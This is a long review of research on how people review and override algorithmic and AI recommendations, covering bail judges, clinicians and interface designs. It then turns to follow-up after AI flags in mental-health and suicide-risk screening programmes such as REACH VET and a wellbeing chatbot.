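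The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and weighed the facts available to it in a similar way, so their advantage seems to come from other information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. Only the weaker judges became noticeably harsher after a vivid case. Skill was fairly stable, as a judge's results in earlier cases helped predict their results in later ones.

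The estimates suggest that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among those they detained would have been only about 9%, which is hard to believe. Either the judges were detaining the safer defendants, or the fitted line is too low as the release rate approaches 100%. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst and best cases beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Simple bounds that didn't use the random assignment of cases to judges would have allowed any share from 0% to 98%.

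These judges also had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm had missed. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A psychiatrist who approves AI-written summaries is in a similar position, while a clinician who phones patients is more like the hotline staff.

### A judge who saw the score at random

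Another way to get around selective labels is to randomise whether the reviewer sees the output. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with a risk score and 1,000 without it. In the cases without the score, the judge releases 150 people who then miss court, compared with 130 in the cases with it. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have missed court if released. The judge must therefore have detained about 20 more of these people when using the score, although we can't tell which ones. If the judge also releases 10 fewer people who do turn up, the score has prevented 20 errors and caused 10. This method works as long as the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

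Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which the judge had to either require cash bail or release the person without it. The judge departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. But the error rate did not change significantly, so the extra agreement brought no clear benefit.

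The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. But they still found that following every recommendation would have led to more needless demands for cash bail. This appears to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm.

The two studies made different comparisons, however. In Dane County, the system recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Since most defendants would not have committed misconduct, the stricter rule was almost bound to require bail unnecessarily more often. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and algorithm at equal release rates. An algorithm can therefore rank people better than a judge and still make worse recommendations because its threshold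 is too low. When reviewers override mostly in one direction, a service should check the threshold before blaming the reviewers. The Dane County results also came from one judge, who might have belonged to the skilled 10%.

Whether reviewers override a recommendation also depends on the consequences for them personally. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, so the extra compliance apparently protected the judges more than the public. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. If a clinic asks reviewers to give written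 reasons for overriding but not for agreeing, they may override less often without making better overrides.

### Whether overrides widen gaps between groups

Overrides can treat groups unequally even when the recommendations do not. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Albright of Kentucky judges, who overrode low- and moderate-risk recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants in Virginia tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from sentencing advice.

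Elsewhere, overrides did little harm or may have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial gaps after Allegheny County introduced its score, and staff did not seem to override high scores more often for families in richer neighbourhoods. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and found that about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so reducing bias did not require giving up accuracy.

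In Colorado, social workers and the algorithm may have corrected each other. Without the algorithm's score, social workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children at similar risk. With it, they investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, and Grimon and Mills detected no offsetting rise in harm. They also estimate that the workers' discretion spared Hispanic and low-income families some investigations that a rule based on the score alone would have required. However, only about 4% of the children were Black, and the narrowing of gaps in harm was not statistically significant.

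Override rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are fair. Suppose clinicians at the invented clinic close 50% of the flagged cases among men and 35% among women. The AI may raise more false alarms about men, in which case the clinicians are right to close more of their cases. Or the clinicians may be too ready to believe men who say they are fine. To find out, the clinic would have to give full diagnostic interviews to a random sample of the men and women whose cases it had closed.

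## Presenting the output so that reviewers judge for themselves

A clinic can change how clinicians respond to an AI's output without changing the AI, for example by hiding the score until they have formed their own view. But a display that leads clinicians to reject more wrong outputs may also lead them to reject more correct ones, and most designs take time that could go to patients.

### Judging before seeing the output

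At the invented clinic, a clinician could finish the phone call and record a probability of depression and the main reason for it before opening the AI's score. The clinician would still know that the AI had flagged the adult, but would not be anchored to a particular number. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that people's self-confidence may also drift towards the confidence an AI displays. This possible drift is a reason to record the clinician's probability as well as a yes or no.

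Xu and colleagues' skin-condition experiment supports this order, since both lay people and physicians coped better with the AI's mistakes when they had judged first. But people may then defend what they have written. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' seven datasets had all answered first, and where the AI was better, their main fault was keeping their own wrong answers. Judging first therefore reduces over-reliance, but may not help a service whose clinicians already dismiss too many correct flags.

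### Having to wait or ask

A cognitive forcing function is a design step that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's suggestion. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

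| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Had to ask, decide first or wait | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but barely changed the overall score. The figures imply that people did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. A clinic might still use it if the errors it prevented were more harmful than the ones it caused.

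The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a wait to a request button. Participants found them more complex than a suggestion shown immediately. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff preference is a poor basis for choosing a design.

A review of reliance measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. But in the experiment closest to mental health, with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence (cited in *AI Watchdog*, 2026). The designs were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

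In *SimClinician* (2025), simulated psychologists accepted the AI's answer much more often when overriding it required a confirmation click. Real psychologists may be less sensitive to a click, but software often asks for confirmation only when the user departs from the default. A clinic that wants independent judgement should make agreeing with the AI take as much effort as disagreeing.

### Confidence that matches the reviewer's own

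Many systems show a probability in the hope that reviewers will rely on the AI when it is confident and on themselves when it is not. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no detectable difference. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) develops one explanation, which is that the AI's confidence can be accurate and still be poorly aligned with the reviewer's own confidence.

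Suppose a clinician and an AI each rate how likely depression is. Their confidence is aligned if depression never becomes less common as both ratings rise or stay the same. If h is the clinician's rating and b is the AI's, then

P(depressed | h, b) ≤ P(depressed | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Calibration does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the AI and the clinician were both calibrated, yet everyone was depressed when both estimated a 40% chance of depression, and nobody was when the clinician estimated 40% and the AI 80%. A clinician who sensibly treated the higher score as stronger evidence would have been wrong about every one of those people.

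With alignment, a clinician needs only one cut-off for the AI's score at each level of their own confidence. A clinician who strongly suspects depression might refer an adult who scores above 5%, while one who doubts it might refer only above 40%. Without alignment, the right decision can switch back and forth as the score rises, so the clinician has to learn it separately for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, that is 52 decisions to learn instead of four cut-offs.

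Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the difficulty by "regret", the total value lost while learning over T cases. If there are H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, then for any learning method there are some problems where regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), regardless of the number of AI confidence levels.

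They then replayed people's decisions from two earlier studies, using eight datasets in all. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned with less regret in seven of the eight, although alignment was never perfect. The learners were algorithms, not people, and they saw the right answer after every case. Clinicians rarely do, and the paper leaves open what happens when the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome.

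*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an online card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. After a poor first guess, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

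However, the researchers had varied alignment by skewing which cards people saw, so the groups also had different evidence. A fourth group saw cards skewed like the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI's probabilities adjusted to players' own confidence. This cut the largest misalignment by almost half but improved the final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. That small improvement is the better guide to what a clinic might gain by adjusting the AI probabilities it shows clinicians. To make the adjustment, the clinic would need the true outcomes and clinicians' own probabilities, recorded before they saw the AI's.

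### Showing a set of possible answers

An AI can also give a set of answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model that scores the possible answers.

Suppose a clinic wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time. It takes nine past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the model has not trained on. For each of these calibration cases, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If a patient had depression and the model had given depression 90%, the score is 0.10. In order, the nine scores are:

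0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, **0.70**, 0.90

The cut-off is the score in position (9 + 1) × 80% = 8, which is 0.70. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a woman 45% for depression, 35% for bipolar disorder, 15% for an anxiety disorder and 5% for no disorder, her set contains depression and bipolar disorder. Seeing both could prompt a clinician to ask about mania before prescribing an antidepressant.

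If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The set leaves out her true diagnosis only if its score comes ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model will need larger sets.

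The 80% describes how the procedure performs on average over patients, not how reliable this woman's set is. The two are easy to confuse. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D, and interprets this as a 95% probability that he has one of them. That does not follow, because the sets may be much less reliable for some kinds of patient than for others.

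| True diagnosis | Patients | Sets containing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common disorder | 900 | 864 (96%) |
| Bipolar disorder | 100 | 36 (36%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

A developer could truthfully advertise 90% coverage for this system, even though it leaves out bipolar disorder for nearly two-thirds of the people who have it. The clinic could instead set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using past patients who had it. For 90% coverage, it would need at least nine such patients per diagnosis, and many more for a stable cut-off. The sets may then grow larger for everyone. A less drastic option is to adjust the scores for how common each diagnosis is. In simulations with photographs of plants and animals, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) reports that this kind of adjustment raised accuracy on the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly on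 the best-served. Even separate cut-offs guarantee coverage only on average within each diagnosis, so the sets could still leave out the correct diagnosis more often for people who answered through an interpreter.

Conformal sets seem to help with some tasks. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which people sorting blurry pictures into 16 categories were right about 77% of the time alone and 85% with the sets. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the participants may also have differed.

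A ranked list of diagnoses without such a guarantee did less well in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases with either no AI or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw five ranked diagnoses did not do significantly better than those with no AI. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis. Some of this gap may arise because the model was wrong about different cases in each format. Even so, a clinic that shows a set of diagnoses should probably not rank them.

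For a yes-or-no question such as whether an adult is depressed, a set can contain only yes, no, both or neither. If it contains both, the AI has in effect abstained, so sets are more useful for choosing between diagnoses than for screening.

### Giving reasons

Explanations should help reviewers notice when an AI has made an obvious mistake or reached a correct answer for bad reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard AI model and others from one that the researchers had made systematically biased. Half of them also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

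| | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study does not rule out some protection. Even with explanations, clinicians did much worse using the biased model than using no AI, so a hospital cannot rely on explanations of this kind to make a biased model safe.

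Written reasons did better in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. But asking the model to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant advantage. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers.

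Orson Xu, who led the skin-condition experiment, told Columbia DBMI why he thinks an AI's explanations mislead lay people more than physicians. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, he said, whereas people with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

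Short reasons that point to evidence help reviewers judge for themselves. A clinician can check in seconds that an adult reported sleeping badly "nearly every day" and stopped an antidepressant in March, and may notice that the answers belong to someone else. If the AI marks a scan with a coloured patch, a radiologist still has to interpret the scan. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Also highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance.

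### A two-part warning

A warning can show a clinician which answers to check most carefully. Qazi and colleagues had earlier shown that planted errors misled trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they tested such a warning by randomly assigning 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without it. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

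The first part of the warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that physicians would not expect it to always be right. The second part gave a percentage and a traffic light for each case, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

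Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is a useful gain, about half the 14-point gap in the earlier trial between physicians given flawed advice and those given sound advice, though the two trials used different models. Because everyone in the warning group saw both parts, the trial cannot show whether the traffic light would work alone.

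Planted errors are also an easy test for the light, because the other models had no reason to make the same mistakes and could readily disagree. When a language model makes its own mistakes, other models may share them, for example because they learned from the same textbooks. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong answers and the other three models fully agree with 30 of them. The clinician would see a green light on those 30 and might check them less carefully than if there were no light. Before using such a warning, a service should find out how many of the AI's real errors get a green light.

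### Withholding advice on some cases

A system can also stay silent where its advice is likely to do harm. Giacchetta and colleagues define the value of showing advice on a type of case as

reviewers' error rate without the advice − their error rate with it

If reviewers misjudge 20% of a certain type of case on their own and 12% with advice, the system should show the advice for that type. If they misjudge 10% on their own and 15% with advice, it should not. The best policy is to show advice where it reduces errors, starting with the cases where it reduces them most if there is a limit on how often it can appear.

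The first test of the method used recorded judgements. When people sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent, always showing them a model's answer lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it on at most 30% of emails, chosen by the method, raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing advice only on the emails where a model was least certain never beat showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases. With the pictures, where advice usually helped, showing it selectively was only about one percentage point more accurate than always showing it.

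Two live studies with 545 people compared the method with letting participants choose when to ask for advice. The method did better on pictures (80% against 77%), but the difference on emails was not significant (82% against 83%). People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when it appeared without a request. Letting reviewers ask for advice may therefore make them more receptive to it, but they don't always know when they need it.

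When an AI sometimes withholds advice, people also respond differently to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make repeated personal-finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. The AI withheld advice at random and its advice was always appropriate, so any difference in acceptance came from the experience of using it. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they had less to reconcile with their own view, while others tended to accept less. The participants were not necessarily professionals, so a clinic could not assume that its psychologists would respond like the self-rated experts.

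A reviewer may also take a lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, as radiologists seem to have done when an AI left a cancer unmarked. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI would advise on only some cases. A clinic should tell its reviewers the same, and its screen should show "no advice on this case" instead of a blank.

### Telling reviewers how cases turned out

Feedback should help reviewers learn when to trust an output, although the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues did not establish that it does. Incomplete feedback could make their judgments worse. If the clinic in the earlier example told its clinicians only how their referrals turned out, they would hear about the 60 needless referrals but not about the 40 depressed adults among the 300 cases they closed. They would naturally conclude that they should refer fewer people, and would then probably miss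 more cases. Interviewing a random 60 of the people whose cases were closed would identify about eight of the missed adults, so clinicians would learn about both kinds of error.

### Time, and what happens after the first session

Each measure uses some of the same 350 clinic hours as the phone calls. The table uses rough assumptions, except for the extra reading time, which is based on the length of Spitzer and colleagues' outputs. Those outputs averaged 189 words with step-by-step reasons and 63 without.

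| Measure | Assumed time | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording a judgement first | 1 minute per call | 12 |
| Waiting before the score appears | 30 seconds per call | 6 |
| Reading a confidence figure or a set | 5 seconds per call | 1 |
| Reading step-by-step reasons | 30 seconds more per call | 6 |
| Checking cases with a red light | 5 minutes on one call in five | 12 |
| Learning when to withhold advice | 500 written cases, judged with and without advice, 5 minutes each time | 83, once |
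| Feedback on closed cases | 60 interviews of an hour | 60 |

The clinic could find one more depressed adult for about every five hours of extra calls. Recording a judgement first takes 12 hours, so it has to prevent two or three wrongly closed cases to be as good a use of time. That seems achievable if clinicians would otherwise wrongly close 40. Feedback has to prevent 12 such errors, but what clinicians learn from it may last beyond one round of screening.

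These sums hold only if the measures keep working over time, and the experiments were too short to test this. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes, Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw nine cases, and the physicians in the warning trial saw six in a single session. A clinician who makes hundreds of decisions may read email during the 30-second wait, enter "50%" for every patient just to get to the score, or stop noticing an orange light that appears on most cases. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated experts accepted less advice as the decisions went on, even though the advice was always appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI occasionally gave no advice, but this was shown only within one experiment.

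The AI will also change, and a new version may make different mistakes, so a traffic light or a conformal cut-off based on the old version may no longer be reliable. Over several months, the clinic could switch a measure on in randomly chosen weeks, then compare clinicians' decisions in the later weeks with and without it.

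## Mental-health screening in use: what happens after a flag

A correct flag helps a person only after a clinician notices it, reaches the person, finds out what is wrong and arranges help. A service can lose people at any of these steps, and improving the AI only helps those it would otherwise have failed to flag.

### A pop-up in neurology clinics

The randomised trial of alerts at Vanderbilt tested whether clinicians act on a flag when the patient is already in the clinic. Walsh and colleagues ran it in neurology clinics, which treat some conditions that raise the risk of suicide, such as Huntington's disease, but do not ask every patient about suicide. Over six months, their model scored patients at check-in for 7,732 visits. In 596 of these (8%), it estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more.

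The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two displays. In one, a pop-up message interrupted the clinician. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the same message. With either display, the clinician decided whether to ask about suicide.

| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive icon (307 visits) |
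| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician decided to assess the risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did, but in 58% of visits they still did not decide to assess the patient. About half of the decisions to assess left no record in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked without writing it down, while others may have run out of time. The icon seems to have had no effect. A year earlier, with no alert, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk.

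Neither group had a recorded suicide attempt, episode of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admission in the 30 days after the visit. The trial therefore gives no evidence on whether the alerts helped patients, and it was far too small to detect a change in suicide attempts.

The model's average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which would mean roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. None were recorded, so the true rate of recorded attempts was probably below about 0.5%. Vanderbilt's records may have missed some attempts, but at the rate found in the earlier validation, where 1 in 271 people in the top group attempted suicide, only about two would be expected. The model may rank patients usefully and still greatly overstate their risk. If so, a clinic that acts at a predicted 2% is treating a missed attempt as far more than 49 times as bad as a needless question.

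### A chatbot that calls in a clinician

Staff who respond to an alert from an app must first find the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, describe how this went for Sona, a wellbeing chatbot built on generative AI. They are affiliated with the clinical affairs department of Digital Therapeutics, Inc. in New York and the psychiatry department at the University of California, Los Angeles. They evaluated Sona's existing safety procedure without a comparison group, so outside researchers need to replicate the results.

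Any answer above "not at all" on the ninth item of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, triggered an alert. That item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The second phase of the study added a language model that checked each completed conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others, and could also raise an alert.

Each alert went to the clinical team's shared messaging channel. The first clinician to take it posted an "eyes" emoji to let colleagues know, then phoned the user. The clinician asked four screening questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the user answered yes to any of them, the clinician asked a fifth question, about thoughts of suicide "right now". If nobody picked up, the clinician emailed a list of crisis services, and the team called up to three more times over three days.

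| Second phase | People |
| --- | --- |
| Completed the first questionnaire | 650 |
| Raised at least one alert | 172 |
| Reached by a clinician | 73 |
| Completed a risk assessment | 53 |
| Completed a safety plan | 15 |

The 172 people raised 284 alerts, 234 through the questionnaire and 50 through conversations. Clinicians completed 71 assessments, and some people had more than one. Of these assessments, 30 were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was acute. Not everyone needs a safety plan, so the last two rows do not necessarily show a failure. But 99 of the 172 people never spoke or wrote to a clinician, so the service could not tell whether their alerts were false alarms or emergencies.

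Slow staff do not explain this, since outreach began a median of 7 minutes after an alert, although the researchers could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 alerts. For alerts from conversations, users waited longer than that measure shows, because the language model processed the transcript only after the conversation ended.

Detection looked much stronger than follow-up contact. On a benchmark of conversations that four clinical experts had labelled, the language model caught all 58 in which someone had active suicidal thoughts (95% interval 94% to 100%) and raised a false alarm on only 2 of 309 others. The benchmark was easier than real life because its comparison conversations contained no ambiguous cases. To look for missed cases among Sona's own users, clinicians reviewed only conversations from people who had already reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire or triggered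 an alert. A user who did neither could have been missed without anyone finding out.

The questionnaire also misses many people who later die by suicide. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides among patients of the VHA, the US veterans' health service, were by people who had screened negative on the same PHQ-9 item.

Still, the largest gains could come from reaching more of the people flagged. Suppose the invented clinic has enough hours to phone all 1,400 adults it flags at its lower threshold, of whom 450 are depressed. If it reaches 42% of them, as with Sona, it will speak to 189 depressed adults. A perfect AI that flagged all 500 depressed adults would raise that number to 210. Keeping the existing AI but reaching 60% would raise it to 270.

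In the one acute case, a questionnaire triggered an alert at the start, and staff tried to reach the person by phone, email and text message without success. Thirty days later the questionnaire triggered another alert. The person again did not pick up the phone, but this time answered text messages and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. If people who avoid the phone are at higher risk than those who answer it, the completed assessments will understate the whole group's risk.

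Text messages may help staff reach more people. In the first phase, when staff could only phone and email, they reached 25 of 81 people (31%). Of the 56 who did not answer the phone, two acknowledged the email. In the second phase, staff could also text, and the share reached rose to 42%. At least 28 of the 98 successful contacts were by text. But the second phase also had longer staffing hours and recruited people with more symptoms, so the rise cannot be attributed to texting alone.

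The chatbot might be even better at reaching people. Of the 99 people whom clinicians never reached in the second phase, 55 went on to have 546 more conversations with Sona. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying prompts or screening questions inside the chatbot for people clinicians can't reach. A simple version could ask the user to choose a time for a call.

Gaps in staffing hours are harder to fix. The service gave the questionnaire only when clinicians were on duty, which by the second phase was around the clock on weekdays. It could not schedule conversations this way, and 8 of the 50 conversation alerts came at the weekend.

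All these figures come from people recruited through paid research platforms, most of whom were employed. At least 60% of the people clinicians reached in the second phase already had mental health support. People who download an app because they want help might be more willing to answer a call, but they might also be more unwell and need more of the clinicians' time.

### Veterans and their own clinicians

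The VHA's REACH VET programme, in which coordinators pass flags to veterans' own clinicians, has been far more successful at reaching people. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, counted how often clinicians followed up flags during the first two years, and McCarthy's later slides extend the figures to 2021. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it.

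| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Someone attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Flagged veterans reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

At the start, the programme reached about the same share of people as Sona did in its first phase, but for a different reason. Most attempts to reach people succeeded, but clinicians made too few of them, and half of the clinicians had not acknowledged the flag. The VHA also had an advantage over a wellbeing app because the veterans were already its patients and the call could come from someone who knew them.

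The averages do not show some of the difficulties coordinators faced. In *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (Government Executive, 2025), coordinators said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond. Support from supervisors also varied between facilities.

Measuring whether the outreach helped is difficult, because the algorithm flags people at a bad time in their lives, and many would have improved anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared the flagged veterans with veterans whose scores fell just short of the cut-off, and with people the algorithm would have flagged before the programme began, whom they found by running it on older records. The table shows the change in the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt, from the six months before the flag to the six months after.

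| | Flagged | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

The raw fall was 10 points, but the estimated effect was only 2, or 5 after adjustment for age and sex (95% interval 3 to 6). Oddly, adjusting for these two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, so the evidence that attempts fell is stronger than the evidence for how much they fell. Flagged veterans were also more likely to get a new safety plan and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

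The programme has not been shown to reduce deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years. Over 24 months, the suicide rate was an estimated 8% lower with the programme, but the 95% interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. Over 12 months, the rate was an estimated 25% higher, which could also have been due to chance. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, several times as many as they had. The programme could therefore be preventing a worthwhile number of deaths, or it could be preventing none.

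*SAFEGUARD*, which describes a prediction programme for the US military, suggests that REACH VET's interventions may be too broad and varied to prevent deaths. Dent and colleagues suggest that REACH VET may work less well for some groups, such as men or people who use more lethal methods. Neither explanation has been tested, and both assume that the programme fails to prevent deaths, which the data are too weak to establish.

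Even perfect outreach would have a limited effect on the number of suicides among VHA patients. Ronald Kessler, who helped to refine the first model, told Government Executive that the flagged 0.1% of patients account for only 2% to 3% of these suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* similarly finds that the model misses 98% of them. Kessler thinks applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients would identify three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

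A second version of the model went live in June 2025. Journalists at The Fuller Project had reported in 2024 that the original gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the developers of the new version used data on more than 7 million veterans, increased the number of predictors from 61 to 650, and found that it performed equitably across demographic groups. The mortality data in Dent and colleagues' study end in 2021, so they cannot show whether the new version works better. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that Congress has nonetheless encouraged the department to keep using prediction, in a funding law that also allocates $698 million to suicide prevention.

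The department also screens veterans by asking them directly. By March 2026, 88% of those who had received its care in the past year had completed an annual screening, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *VA Reports Record Levels of Veteran Suicide Risk Screening and Follow-Up Evaluations* (2026). Of those found to be at risk, 96% had a follow-up evaluation and a support plan within 24 hours. A service can contact people much more easily when they are already in its care, but this screening will miss anyone who does not disclose suicidal thoughts.

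### Self-referral by chatbot in England

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, uses AI earlier in the process. In about 40% of its local services, people can refer themselves through a chatbot called Limbic Access, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). The chatbot collects contact details, symptoms and questionnaire scores, and writes a report for the clinician who will assess the person.

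If someone indicates a high acute risk, such as an intention to die by suicide, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and sends the local service a "crisis alert" (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*). If there are concerns about risk, a healthcare professional contacts the person.

A clinician assesses everyone the service accepts, whatever the chatbot concludes. This makes the chatbot's mistakes easier to correct than those of the invented clinic's AI, which leaves most adults without any human contact. Someone who plays down their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot will still meet a person who can ask again. However, people for whom the service is unsuitable get a letter instead of an assessment, and in some places an administrator checks eligibility. A local service should check what information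 those decisions are based on, because a clinician may never speak to the people it turns away.

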